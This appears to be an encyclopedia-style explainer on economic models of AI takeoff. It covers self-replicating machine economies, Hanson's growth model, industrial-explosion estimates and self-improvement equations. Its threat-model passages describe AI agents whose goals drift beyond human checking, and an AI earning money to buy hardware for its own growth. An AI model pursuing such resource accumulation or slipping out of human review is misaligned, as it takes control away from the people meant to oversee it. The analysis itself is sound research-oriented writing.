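# Economic models of AI takeoff: how AI could outcompete humans for resources

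## What is the economic route to AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical future in which AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens to most of the world's resources. In the familiar version, it happens suddenly, when one system rewrites its own software until nobody can match it, or when it attacks. Economic models of AI takeoff describe a slower, economic route, in which AI becomes dominant through production, trade and reinvestment. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, measured by either capability or economic output. The economist Robin Hanson described the growth behind this route in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He argued that machines that did most important mental tasks as well as people do would be enough for very rapid growth, however slowly their intelligence improved.

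Suppose a freight company replaces its dispatchers with AI workers that cost less. It spends the savings on more AI workers and automated trucks, and its competitors have to do the same or lose their customers. Chip plants and robot factories automate too, and soon machines make most of the machines. If this machine-run part of the economy starts at 1% of output and grows 25% a year while the rest grows 2% (these rates are illustrative), the two parts are equal in size after about 23 years. After 45 years, the part that people still run is about 1% of the total, even though it has more than doubled in size.

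Shareholders own the AI-run companies at first. But they spend a good part of their dividends, AI managers make decisions that no shareholder can understand, and the companies that pay out the least to anyone grow fastest. After a few decades, people hold a small share of output and resources, without any AI system having rapidly rewritten itself.

### The argument in six premises

The scenario rests on six premises, which later sections test.

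1. Intelligence is productive. More of it, applied to work or to research, raises output.
2. An economy can build machine workers out of its own output. Part of what it makes this year can become next year's chips, robots and data centres.
3. Growth then compounds without humans. More machine workers produce more output, which pays for more machine workers, and the slow growth of the human population no longer sets the pace.
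4. Human labour loses its bargaining value. An employer who can buy a machine worker has little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs.
5. Human ownership erodes or gives way. Either people's share of capital shrinks through ordinary saving and investment, or whoever commands the machines stops honouring people's claims. (Capital here means everything productive that can be built and owned, from chips and robots to power plants.)
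6. Control follows resources. Whoever directs most of the economy ends up directing most other things too.

Premise 2 departs from economic history. Machines have taken over much manufacturing work, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that human labour always complemented them, so anyone who stockpiled machines eventually ran short of people to operate them. Human-level AI together with dextrous robots could remove that limit. The change would probably start gradually, because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots. After that, machines and the factories they run would produce more machines, and the stock of machine workers would grow with output. This self-replication is different from self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes later AI more capable. The six premises need only self-replication, although self-improvement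 would speed everything up.

RAND, an American research organisation, found substantial economic incentives to make AI autonomous rather than keep it as an assistant. It compared a "Tool World", in which AI strictly assists people, with an "Agent World", in which autonomous AI can replace human workers completely. The comparison assumes that the autonomous systems are safe and do what people intend, which nobody has shown, so its figures are an upper bound on the gains from autonomy.

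Premises 5 and 6 have a partial precedent in Britain, where landowners dominated politics in the eighteenth century. According to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), factories then earned much higher returns than land, and industrialists who had started with far less wealth rapidly overtook the landed class. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe factory owners gaining economic power first and a political voice afterwards. The industrialists did not need to confiscate the landowners' estates. However, both groups were people living under the same law, and whether AI systems would respect human property in the same way is an open question.

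Economics supports some of the premises better than others. Growth models can derive premise 3 from premises 1 and 2, and they are useful for analyzing wages. They are almost no help in assessing premises 5 and 6, because they usually assume that owners receive the return on what they own. If the first four premises hold and premise 5 fails, people stop working and live on dividends, in some cases very comfortably.

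### The economic tools

A production function gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. With two inputs, capital K and labour L, economists write Y = F(K, L), where Y is output. They usually assume that doubling every input doubles output because, as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains, one could set up an identical copy of every existing process. Ideas are a special case, since any number of people can use the chain rule at once. Most of the disagreement about AI and growth concerns the harder case of doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same.

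The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market it sets the input's price. If a worker adds $30 an hour and her employer pays $20, a rival firm can gain by offering her more. Marginal product is easy to confuse with average product, which is total output divided by the number of workers. If robots let a warehouse ship ten times as many parcels with the same staff, average product rises tenfold. But if one more person would add nothing to output, nobody will bid for that person. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation widens the gap between average and marginal productivity, so higher productivity does not guarantee higher wages.

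Factor shares describe how income is divided among the inputs to production. The labour share is the fraction of total income that people receive as wages. It was about two-thirds in rich countries when Hanson wrote in 2008, and it has been steady enough over long periods for economists to treat its constancy as a basic fact about industrial growth. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports a marked fall in the United States since the 1980s, but this is small compared with the fall towards zero in some models of AI.

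Whether the share falls that far depends on whether labour and capital are gross complements or gross substitutes. Workers and hammers are complements, so the scarcer one limits output, and a workshop with ten workers gains nothing from an eleventh hammer. A robot that can hammer by itself is a substitute for a worker, so output can keep growing when only the number of robots grows.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to the other, and buyers respond by using 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. Below 1 the inputs are gross complements; above 1 they are gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey for readers from outside economics as well as within it, use a standard formula that covers both cases. Without its technology terms it is

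Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity.

The table applies the formula to an economy that keeps one unit of labour while its capital grows from 1 unit to 100.

| Labour and capital are | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross complements (elasticity 0.5) | 0.5 → 0.99 | 50% → 99% | 0.25 → 0.98 |
| Gross substitutes (elasticity 2) | 4 → 121 | 50% → 9% | 2 → 11 |
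| Perfect substitutes | 2 → 101 | 50% → 1% | 1 → 1 |

When capital and labor are complements, a hundred times the capital less than doubles output, and nearly all the income goes to the scarce worker. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the worker's share of income collapses, but the wage rises more than fivefold. With perfect substitution, the wage does not change. Wages do not fall in any row. For them to fall, a model needs another feature, such as a fixed factor (an input in fixed supply, like land) or robots so profitable that investors stop equipping human workers.

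The top row is closest to the present. In the later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity at no more than one. They define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. The economic route therefore requires a change in how the economy works, and a few jobs that are hard to automate could prevent it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes scenarios in which AI takes over much cognitive work but some essential tasks still need people. Output rises at first, but the scarcity of human thinking then holds it back. A task that limits output in this way, however well everything else goes, is called a bottleneck task.

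The last tool is the distinction between exponential growth and anything faster. With perfect substitution and the technology terms restored, the production function is Y = AK + BL. B measures how productive a worker is, and Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines a machine can build per year. If A stays fixed and investors save a steady fraction of output, the machine stock grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If A rises, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. In an extreme case, the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, then two, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit within sixteen years and output becomes infinite on paper. Physics rules out infinite output, as Trammell and Korinek say of all such curves. The practical question is how long an economy could follow one before land, energy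 or some other limit stopped it.

### Three ways of losing

"Humans lose out to AI" can mean that people get a shrinking share of total resources, that they become poor, or that they no longer decide what happens. Much of the debate goes wrong because each side means a different one.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes an almost pure case of people losing share. In its "dual economy", people and AI systems build up physical capital side by side, and the AI systems respect human property. The human part of the economy doesn't have to shrink, but the AI part grows faster, until the human share approaches zero and the AI systems capture all the gains from faster growth. People in such an economy could still be at least as rich as they are now.

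Impoverishment means becoming poorer in absolute terms, which can happen to a large group even during an economic boom. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the real wages of British handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820, while cotton was becoming one of the country's largest industries.

Loss of control may not show up in income figures. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI agents do more and more of the work and people can check a shrinking part of it. Once the agents' goals have drifted far enough from what people intended, each additional agent diverts more resources than it adds in verified output, even as measured activity soars. The paper attributes the problem to incentives. Each company keeps the profit from deploying more agents, while everyone bears the cost of unchecked work, so companies check too little.

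These losses can happen separately. Britain's landowners lost their lead in wealth and then their hold on politics, but they did not become poor. In the freight scenario, people could keep all their stock and still lose control if the managers made too many decisions, too quickly, for people to review. Strictly speaking, takeover means the loss of control. A shrinking share matters mainly because of premise 6, so the reply that people will be richer than ever answers only the claim about poverty.

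Humans also do not own resources as a single group. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, compares a world with human-level AI to states that live off oil or minerals and neglect their citizens because their revenue does not come from taxing people's work. In that world, powerful people would lose their reason to invest in everyone else, and most humans would lose control even though some kept it.

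### A short history of the idea

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. By 1821 he had changed his mind and added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his main work. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress, which he saw as a member of Parliament, probably influenced him.

In the chapter's worked example, a capitalist has £20,000 and spends £13,000 of it on wages each year. He sets half his men to building a machine. At the end of the year he owns the machine, worth £7,500, and half the usual output of food and necessaries, also worth £7,500. He takes his normal profit of £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages. His capital and profit are the same as before, but the fund that employs his workers has fallen by more than half. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*,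 Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He expected higher savings to restore the demand for labour in time, and he warned that a country which held machines back would drive its capital abroad. He thought there would always be some demand for workers, because a machine "cannot be made but with the contribution of their labour". Premise 2 contradicts this. In a letter of June 1821, Ricardo himself wrote that if machines could do everything that workers did, "there would be no demand for labor".

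The idea of self-improving machines has a separate origin in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, opens his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph.

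Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* returns to Ricardo's question with a standard growth model in which machines first raise wages and may later lower them. The paper dates from about 1998, though Trammell and Korinek cite it as a 2001 working paper. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on a blog whether a single self-improving system could outrun the rest of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this sudden version of takeover to a wide audience. It also has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which many AI systems compete and none controls the rest.

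Academic economists mostly took up the subject later. Anders Sandberg had surveyed models of a technological singularity in 2013, but Trammell and Korinek note that most of those models did not attempt to show how AI would fit into standard economics. From about 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, among others, began to do so. Newer papers examine who ends up owning the machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), for example, combines models of automation with theories of saving and distribution. The AI company Anthropic has published a scenario model alongside a working paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors. According to The State of AI, the model's mildest setting gives AI roughly the economic effect of the internet, while in its most extreme setting the economy doubles every four and a half years.

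## How fast could an economy grow if machines built machines?

The claim that growth could compound without humans follows from a few lines of algebra. Start with the economy of perfect substitutes, Y = AK + BL, where each machine produces enough in a year to build A more machines. Owners spend a fraction s of machine income on new machines, and a fraction d of the existing machines wears out. Over a year the stock changes by

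sAK − dK,

so it grows at the rate sA − d. Neither the number of machines nor the number of people appears in this rate. A thousand machines and a billion machines expand by the same percentage, which makes the growth exponential. Economists call this the AK model.

Suppose that A = 0.6, s = 0.5 and d = 0.1. A machine's output in a year is worth 0.6 of a new machine. Its owner consumes half of that and invests the other 0.3, of which 0.1 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining 0.2 is growth of 20% a year, and with continuous compounding the stock doubles every three and a half years. To keep the case simple, workers save nothing, and their number and productivity stay the same. If wages are 60 out of a total income of 100 at the start, the economy develops like this:

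| Year | Wages | Machine income | Labour share | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 8% |
| 10 | 60 | 296 | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 60 | 2,184 | 3% | 19% |

Even if workers' productivity rose by 2% a year, the labour share would still fall to about 20% after ten years and 4% after twenty. Total output grows by only 8% a year at first because less than half of all income goes to machines. The early stage could therefore look like an unusually strong boom.

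If A improves by 3% a year, the machine stock grows faster than exponentially, by 20% a year at first, 30% after ten years and 45% after twenty. By then it is about 500 times its original size, compared with 55 times if A stays fixed. Trammell and Korinek expect investors to look for ways to improve A. While labour is the scarce input, the profitable inventions are mostly those that make workers more productive. Once machines no longer need workers, making machines that copy themselves faster becomes profitable.

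### Who pays for the machines?

The rate sA − d is positive only if owners save enough. In the example, the stock of machines shrinks if they reinvest less than a sixth of machine income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* uses the term "breakaway" for the point at which saving out of machine income alone can finance further automation. Before that point, workers' savings still pay for some of the machines, so automation can undermine itself by cutting the wages those savings come from. But the paper also finds that a shift of income towards the owners of machines can bring breakaway closer, even when the latest round of automation slightly lowers total output.

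Whether such a shift raises saving depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller fraction of their income than people who live on capital, so the shift would help fund further automation. They also cite models in which retirees hold most of the capital and spend it down. High returns could in principle lead owners to save less, because they would need less saving to reach a given target. But under the usual assumptions about investors, if A keeps rising, the return on saving becomes too large for this effect to stop growth from accelerating. The effect could do so only if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they grew richer.

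### Hanson's model

The AK model has no land or other scarce input, and it starts with machines that can already do everything. Hanson removed both simplifications. His production function is

Y = T · L^α · K^β · M^γ,

where T is the general level of technology (Hanson's own symbol is A), L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including people's education. The exponents measure how much each input matters: with α = 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. Hanson set β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The three add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He chose these diminishing returns deliberately, to keep his estimates conservative and growth steady.

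Labour is the sum of two populations, L = H + U, where H is humans and U is machines intelligent enough to take a person's job. At first U is zero, because computers powerful enough to replace people cost more than they would earn. Computer prices keep falling, however, and eventually a computer earns as much in a human job as it does in ordinary computing. Investors then build machine workers for as long as the two uses pay equally well. The model therefore has no date on which somebody invents machine intelligence, only a price at which it starts to pay. (From then on, wages follow computer prices down, a result that belongs with the later discussion of wages.)

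Along a path of steady growth, the formula for output growth is

g_Y = (g_T + h·g_H + c·p) / (1 − β − c).

Here g_T is the growth of general technology, g_H is the growth of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights h and c cover the work that humans and computers do, respectively. They add up to 0.27 in every case, so automation moves weight from h to c. Hanson assumed that technology grows 1% a year, the population grows 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.347.

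| | h | c | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine intelligence | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Exclusively human jobs keep a 5% share | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |

In the middle row, the numerator is 0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347, or about 0.104, and the denominator is 1 − 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23, which gives about 0.45. The last row covers services that customers want from a real person, perhaps for status. This modest amount of protected human work slows this economy's growth without stopping it.

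Moving weight from h to c shrinks the denominator from 0.48 to 0.23, because people can now build labour out of output. It also means that the steep fall in computer prices affects 27% of production instead of 2%. This second change accounts for nearly all of the faster growth, so Hanson's tenfold acceleration depends partly on his forecast of hardware prices. If computer prices stopped falling, growth after full automation would be 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before. If they halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be about 25%.

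Modest changes to the assumptions can also make growth much faster. Raising the three exponents by a fifth, while lowering technology growth so that the economy starts from about the same rate, brings the doubling time under six months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with accumulated production experience. In that version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate at all. Such sensitivity to a change of one percentage point makes the model a poor forecasting tool, and Hanson kept to the version with steady technology growth.

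To show that such growth rates were not absurd, Hanson pointed to his own extrapolation of past accelerations in world growth. Its median forecast, with large uncertainty, was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That did not happen in 2025, which is evidence against the extrapolation but not against the growth model, since the model gives no date. A more serious limitation of the model is that its machines never wear out and are ready for work as soon as someone pays for them.

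### Why automating production is enough

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would greatly accelerate growth and push labour's share of income towards zero, even if human researchers kept improving technology at their usual pace. Automating research as well, which is central to many accounts of AI takeoff, can speed growth much further (the next section covers this).

The argument for faster growth is that capital now needs workers, who are scarce, so an economy can keep growing only by making each worker more productive. Rich countries have done this at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If machines can replace workers, investing saved output adds to both capital and labor, and growth no longer depends on inventions that make existing workers more productive.

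This could happen without a breakthrough that makes robots cheap. Suppose that a robot able to do any job costs $1 million and that its price never falls. A firm whose workers are already well equipped gains little from giving them more equipment, so at some point it gains more by buying a robot as an additional worker. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the model, if equipment has a one-third share of production, that point comes when equipment per worker passes $500,000, which ordinary growth would eventually achieve. They infer that rapid growth and a falling labour share are likely at some time in the future, provided that machines able to do all work are possible at some price, however high.

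The fall in the labour share depends on what the machines can make. Machines might be able to build mines, factories and other machines without people but still need people to produce what consumers buy. Consumption growth then depends on how well machines can substitute for people in producing consumer goods and services. In a borderline case between complements and substitutes, consumption grows rapidly and workers keep a constant share of the income from producing it. If machines and people are strict complements, the stock of machines explodes while consumption stays tied to the productivity of human workers. Trammell and Korinek set the borderline case aside as too special to rely on, but it still shows that the stock of machines and consumption can grow at different rates.

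### What happens when land is fixed?

The AK model gives endless growth because output rises exactly in proportion to the number of machines. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the result depends on that exact proportionality. If output rises with K^α, where K is the number of machines, and α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and saving alone can no longer sustain growth.

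The objection is mathematically correct, but growth can continue for a very long time before it stops. The size of the fixed part of the economy matters much more than whether there is one. In the earlier example, without human labour and with α at 0.95, growth starts at 20% a year and falls to 17% when there are ten times as many machines, and to 11% when there are a thousand times as many. It stops when the stock is about 3.5 billion times its original size. With Hanson's 0.77 instead, growth falls below 8% by the first tenfold increase and stops at about 120 times the original stock.

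Technological progress changes the picture again, because it keeps offsetting the diminishing returns. Let a be the combined share of all inputs that people can reproduce, and let the remaining 1 − a belong to land and other inputs in fixed supply. If technology grows at rate g, then output growth has two parts: g itself, and a times the growth of the reproducible inputs. In the long run those inputs grow as fast as output, since people build them from it. So

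g_Y = g + a·g_Y, which gives g_Y = g / (1 − a).

Before automation, only ordinary capital is reproducible. Its share, a, is about a third, so long-run growth is 1.5 times g, the rate of technological improvement. After automation, machines also do the work that people used to do. With a 5% land share, a rises to 0.95 and growth is 20 times g. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth rises from 1.5% to 20%, more than a tenfold increase. With a 10% land share, growth rises less than sevenfold.

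Adding land changes the AK model's results in two ways. With a fixed pace of technological progress, growth is exponential at most, and without progress it eventually stops. The growth rate also approaches its long-run level slowly when the land share is small. With the saving and wear of the earlier example, closing half the gap between the starting rate and the long-run rate takes about 45 years. For the first few decades, therefore, how much owners save and what a machine costs to copy are a better guide to growth than the formula for the long-run rate.

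The formula assumes that natural resources will keep earning 5% of income while everything else multiplies. Trammell and Korinek report that resources earn less than 5% today and that this share is not rising noticeably. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if resources and machines are gross complements, the owners of resources collect a growing share of income, and growth eventually stalls. Studies that Trammell and Korinek cite find that energy is hard to replace with other inputs over short periods and much easier to replace over long ones. Energy is therefore less of a concern for growth spread over a century than for an economy that doubles every year or two.

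### How fast could real factories copy themselves?

The value of A still has to be estimated. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, is one recent attempt to put figures on an automated economy. In its model, investment in chips and research increases computing power, more computing power lets AI perform more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Expanding capital quickly costs extra, and users can add a fixed input such as land. A single planner, representing all the world's firms and governments, chooses how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time.

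In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in their model's default run passes 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. In a more pessimistic version, investors are unsure how far automation can go, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

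These figures are weak evidence about dates. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely, and the recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion. Real investment was much lower, and they could not fully explain why. Epoch AI also notes that AI in GATE replaces human labour in every task without needing a robot or other equipment. GATE therefore gives no estimate of how long physical machines take to reproduce. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and this omission lowers its growth estimates.

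*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machining go into a truck. Companion tables show how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate from such data the fastest rate at which the whole system can expand if all output goes back into it. His growth rate is the equivalent of A − d for an economy with hundreds of industries.

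Binder's calculation assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts, gives the details, and its first part adds costs to the estimate one at a time. Each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Added to the estimate | Doubling time, factories run as they are now | Doubling time, factories run day and night |
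|---|---|---|
| Nothing (labour is free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Dearer minerals and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots makes little difference because they pay for themselves so quickly. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock earns back its price in about six weeks. The $30,000 price is a guess about mass production, since humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, though Binder's essay plays down such an increase. The computing cost is even less certain because it depends on an estimate of the brain's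 processing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. A tenfold test covers only part of that range.

The last row depends on how much people choose to consume, and competition could push consumption down. Imagine two countries that start with the same output and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. The same arithmetic applies to competing companies.

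An estimate of about a year agrees with earlier work cited in the series, including Hanson's model and a 2025 analysis of an "industrial explosion" by Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all of these estimates assume that machines can do every job.

Energy is the most serious physical limit. Mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer ores would hardly slow growth, but building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to nuclear power at the costs expected for 2030 lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.4, before accounting for delays or consumption. Solar power with four hours of battery storage gives 1.5 years, though in a discussion of the first part Binder agreed with a reader that four hours would not be enough. Another reader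 suspected that production of the most advanced chips could not double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that one of the broader industry categories could contain a hidden bottleneck.

Production methods could also change from those of 2017. American industry has spent seventy years replacing expensive workers with machinery, which uses more capital for each ton of steel. With nearly free robot labour, some methods from 1947 would be cheaper than current ones. Firms could also do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time with such changes at four to eight months. Most of that gain depends on uncertain guesses about how cheaply firms could build short-lived equipment or how far they could replace machinery with labour. Dropping what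 exists only for human workers is the best-supported change, and it alone gives a doubling time of between nine and ten months.

Construction time then becomes a tighter limit. If new capital takes τ years to start working, today's additions come from the smaller stock that existed τ years ago. An economy that would grow at rate r without delays grows instead at the rate g that satisfies

g = r·e^(−gτ).

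Better machines add less and less to growth when most of them sit unused until a building is ready. With a half-year delay, doubling r from 0.8 to 1.6 raises g from 0.59 to 0.98, but with a two-year delay it raises g only from 0.38 to 0.54.

### The first few years

A doubling time of one year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction, but machinery makes up about 1% of American output today, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. It measures progress by the growth of electricity and other utilities, because everything needs energy and the sector is slow to expand. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to start working, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another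 2.3. Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth further, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

A small group of determined investors could set off this growth without the whole economy taking part. In a simpler version of the calculation, investors put a fixed fraction of national output into a self-reproducing machine sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of national output, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. The smaller investment delays the doubling by only a few years because the machine sector's growth compounds.

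Growth would start from a very small robot industry. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do have productive uses, reached about 570,000 a year and took eight years to double.

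Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a limb. Current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year if robot makers got all of it. They judge that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Factories sustained growth of this kind for years in past emergencies such as the Second World War, when American fighter production went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year.

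Binder's transition model has more than 20 million robots working around the fourth year after full automation. That falls within Denain and Rivière's plausible range if production keeps growing quickly for another year, but it is well beyond the range they call clearly achievable. Their estimate assumes human engineers and factory workers throughout and leaves out robots that help build robots. They expect robots' help to become crucial only after many capable robots are already working.

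## Does the economic route need AI that improves itself?

Machines that copy themselves can make an economy grow very fast, even if each new machine is no more capable than the last. Self-improvement also matters because it could start rapid growth while people still do most jobs, and it could let one AI project get far ahead of every rival.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses a simple ratio for how fast a system becomes more capable:

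rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's capability by one unit. A research team that has already found the easy improvements faces high recalcitrance and may make little progress even if it is large and talented.

At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, follows Bostrom in assuming that a system that keeps improving will eventually contribute far more than its developers do. Optimisation power is then proportional to the system's own capability, I, and the ratio becomes

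dI/dt = c·I / R(I),

where dI/dt is the rate of improvement, c is a constant and R(I) is the recalcitrance at capability I. The three systems in the table all start with a capability of 1 and gain 0.1 a year at first.

| As capability rises, recalcitrance | Growth | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 |
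| Falls in proportion | Explosive | 2 | 10 |

Self-improvement doesn't necessarily lead to explosive growth. If recalcitrance falls, capability mathematically becomes infinite after ten years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the AI's progress never speeds up, even though it does all its own research, because the problems get harder exactly as fast as it gets better at solving them. If the problems get harder more slowly than that, growth is polynomial. Capability might rise with the square or cube of time, so the yearly gains get bigger while the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

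Bostrom suggests Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, as a possible example of falling recalcitrance. If a fixed research effort keeps doubling performance at regular intervals, each added unit of performance must take less effort than the last. But Hoffman points out that the effort was not fixed, since chip companies kept putting more resources into development and manufacturing. He cites a 2013 comparison of industries with exponentially falling costs, in which production took less time to double than costs took to halve. Costs in those industries may have fallen because firms were producing more and more, and Hoffman considers the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous.

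### An AI that earns money for hardware

Bostrom's equation describes a system that works only on itself. An AI also needs chips, and it could earn the money to buy them by working for other people. Hoffman's extension lets an AI divide its effort between improving its own software, S, and earning money for hardware, H. Its capability is

I = S^a · H^b,

where a and b measure how much each input matters. If a is 0.3, software that is 1% better raises capability by about 0.3%. With a share x of its effort going into software, the two inputs grow as follows:

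dS/dt = p·x·I and dH/dt = q·(1 − x)·I.

Here p is how much a unit of effort improves software, and q is how much hardware the earnings from a unit of effort will buy.

To find the best x, compare what one more unit of effort adds in each use. Spent on software, it raises capability by the fraction a·p/S. Spent on earning money, it raises capability by b·q/H. The AI should shift effort towards whichever use adds more until the two are equal, which happens when

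S/H = a·p / (b·q).

To keep that ratio, it has to add software and hardware in the same proportion, so p·x / (q·(1 − x)) must also equal S/H. Setting the two expressions equal gives x/(1 − x) = a/b, or

x = a / (a + b).

Under this rule, the cost of hardware does not affect the division of effort. Expensive hardware slows the AI down and leaves it with fewer units, but each unit is then worth more, and the two effects cancel. Hoffman argues that the rule also holds if hardware gets steadily cheaper. That is only approximately right, because keeping the balance then takes some extra effort on hardware, but the correction makes trade more important.

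Suppose that a = 0.3 and b = 0.7. The AI does best by putting 30% of its effort into its own software and 70% into trade, so most of what it does is ordinary business. An AI that refused to trade and kept its original hardware would do much worse. Its capability would eventually grow only as time to the power 0.43, so each doubling of capability would multiply the elapsed time by about five. Working on software alone leads to an explosion only if a by itself is greater than 1.

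Outside investors can do the trading in place of the AI. In this example, they could supply up to 70% of the total resources, all as hardware, while the AI spent all its own effort on software. A well-funded project could therefore appear to grow only by improving itself, yet depend on the wider economy for most of its growth.

How fast the AI grows depends on a + b. If its software and hardware both double, its capability rises by a factor of 2^(a+b), and so does the effort it can put into the next doubling.

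- If a + b is 1, effort has doubled too, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. Growth is exponential.
- If a + b is 0.8, effort has risen by only 74%, and the next doubling takes about 15% longer. Growth is polynomial.
- If a + b is 1.2, effort has risen by 130%, and the next doubling takes about 13% less time. Growth is explosive.

This classification fails if capability is only the logarithm of the product, which is how Hoffman first sets up the model. The rule for dividing effort still works, because whatever maximises the product also maximises its logarithm. But if a and b are both 1, their sum of 2 suggests an explosion, even though doubling both software and hardware would add a fixed amount to capability instead of multiplying it. Each doubling would take longer than the one before, and progress would become very slow.

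Which version is more realistic depends on what capability means. Twice as many copies of an AI can do roughly twice as much work, which fits the product. The logarithm fits better if an AI's value depends on how clever its best single copy is and each doubling of computing power improves that copy by a similar amount.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected that a system able to redesign its own thinking would make most of its gains internally. Hanson expected the gains to come from many innovations spread across the economy, which AI projects would buy, sell and copy as companies do now.

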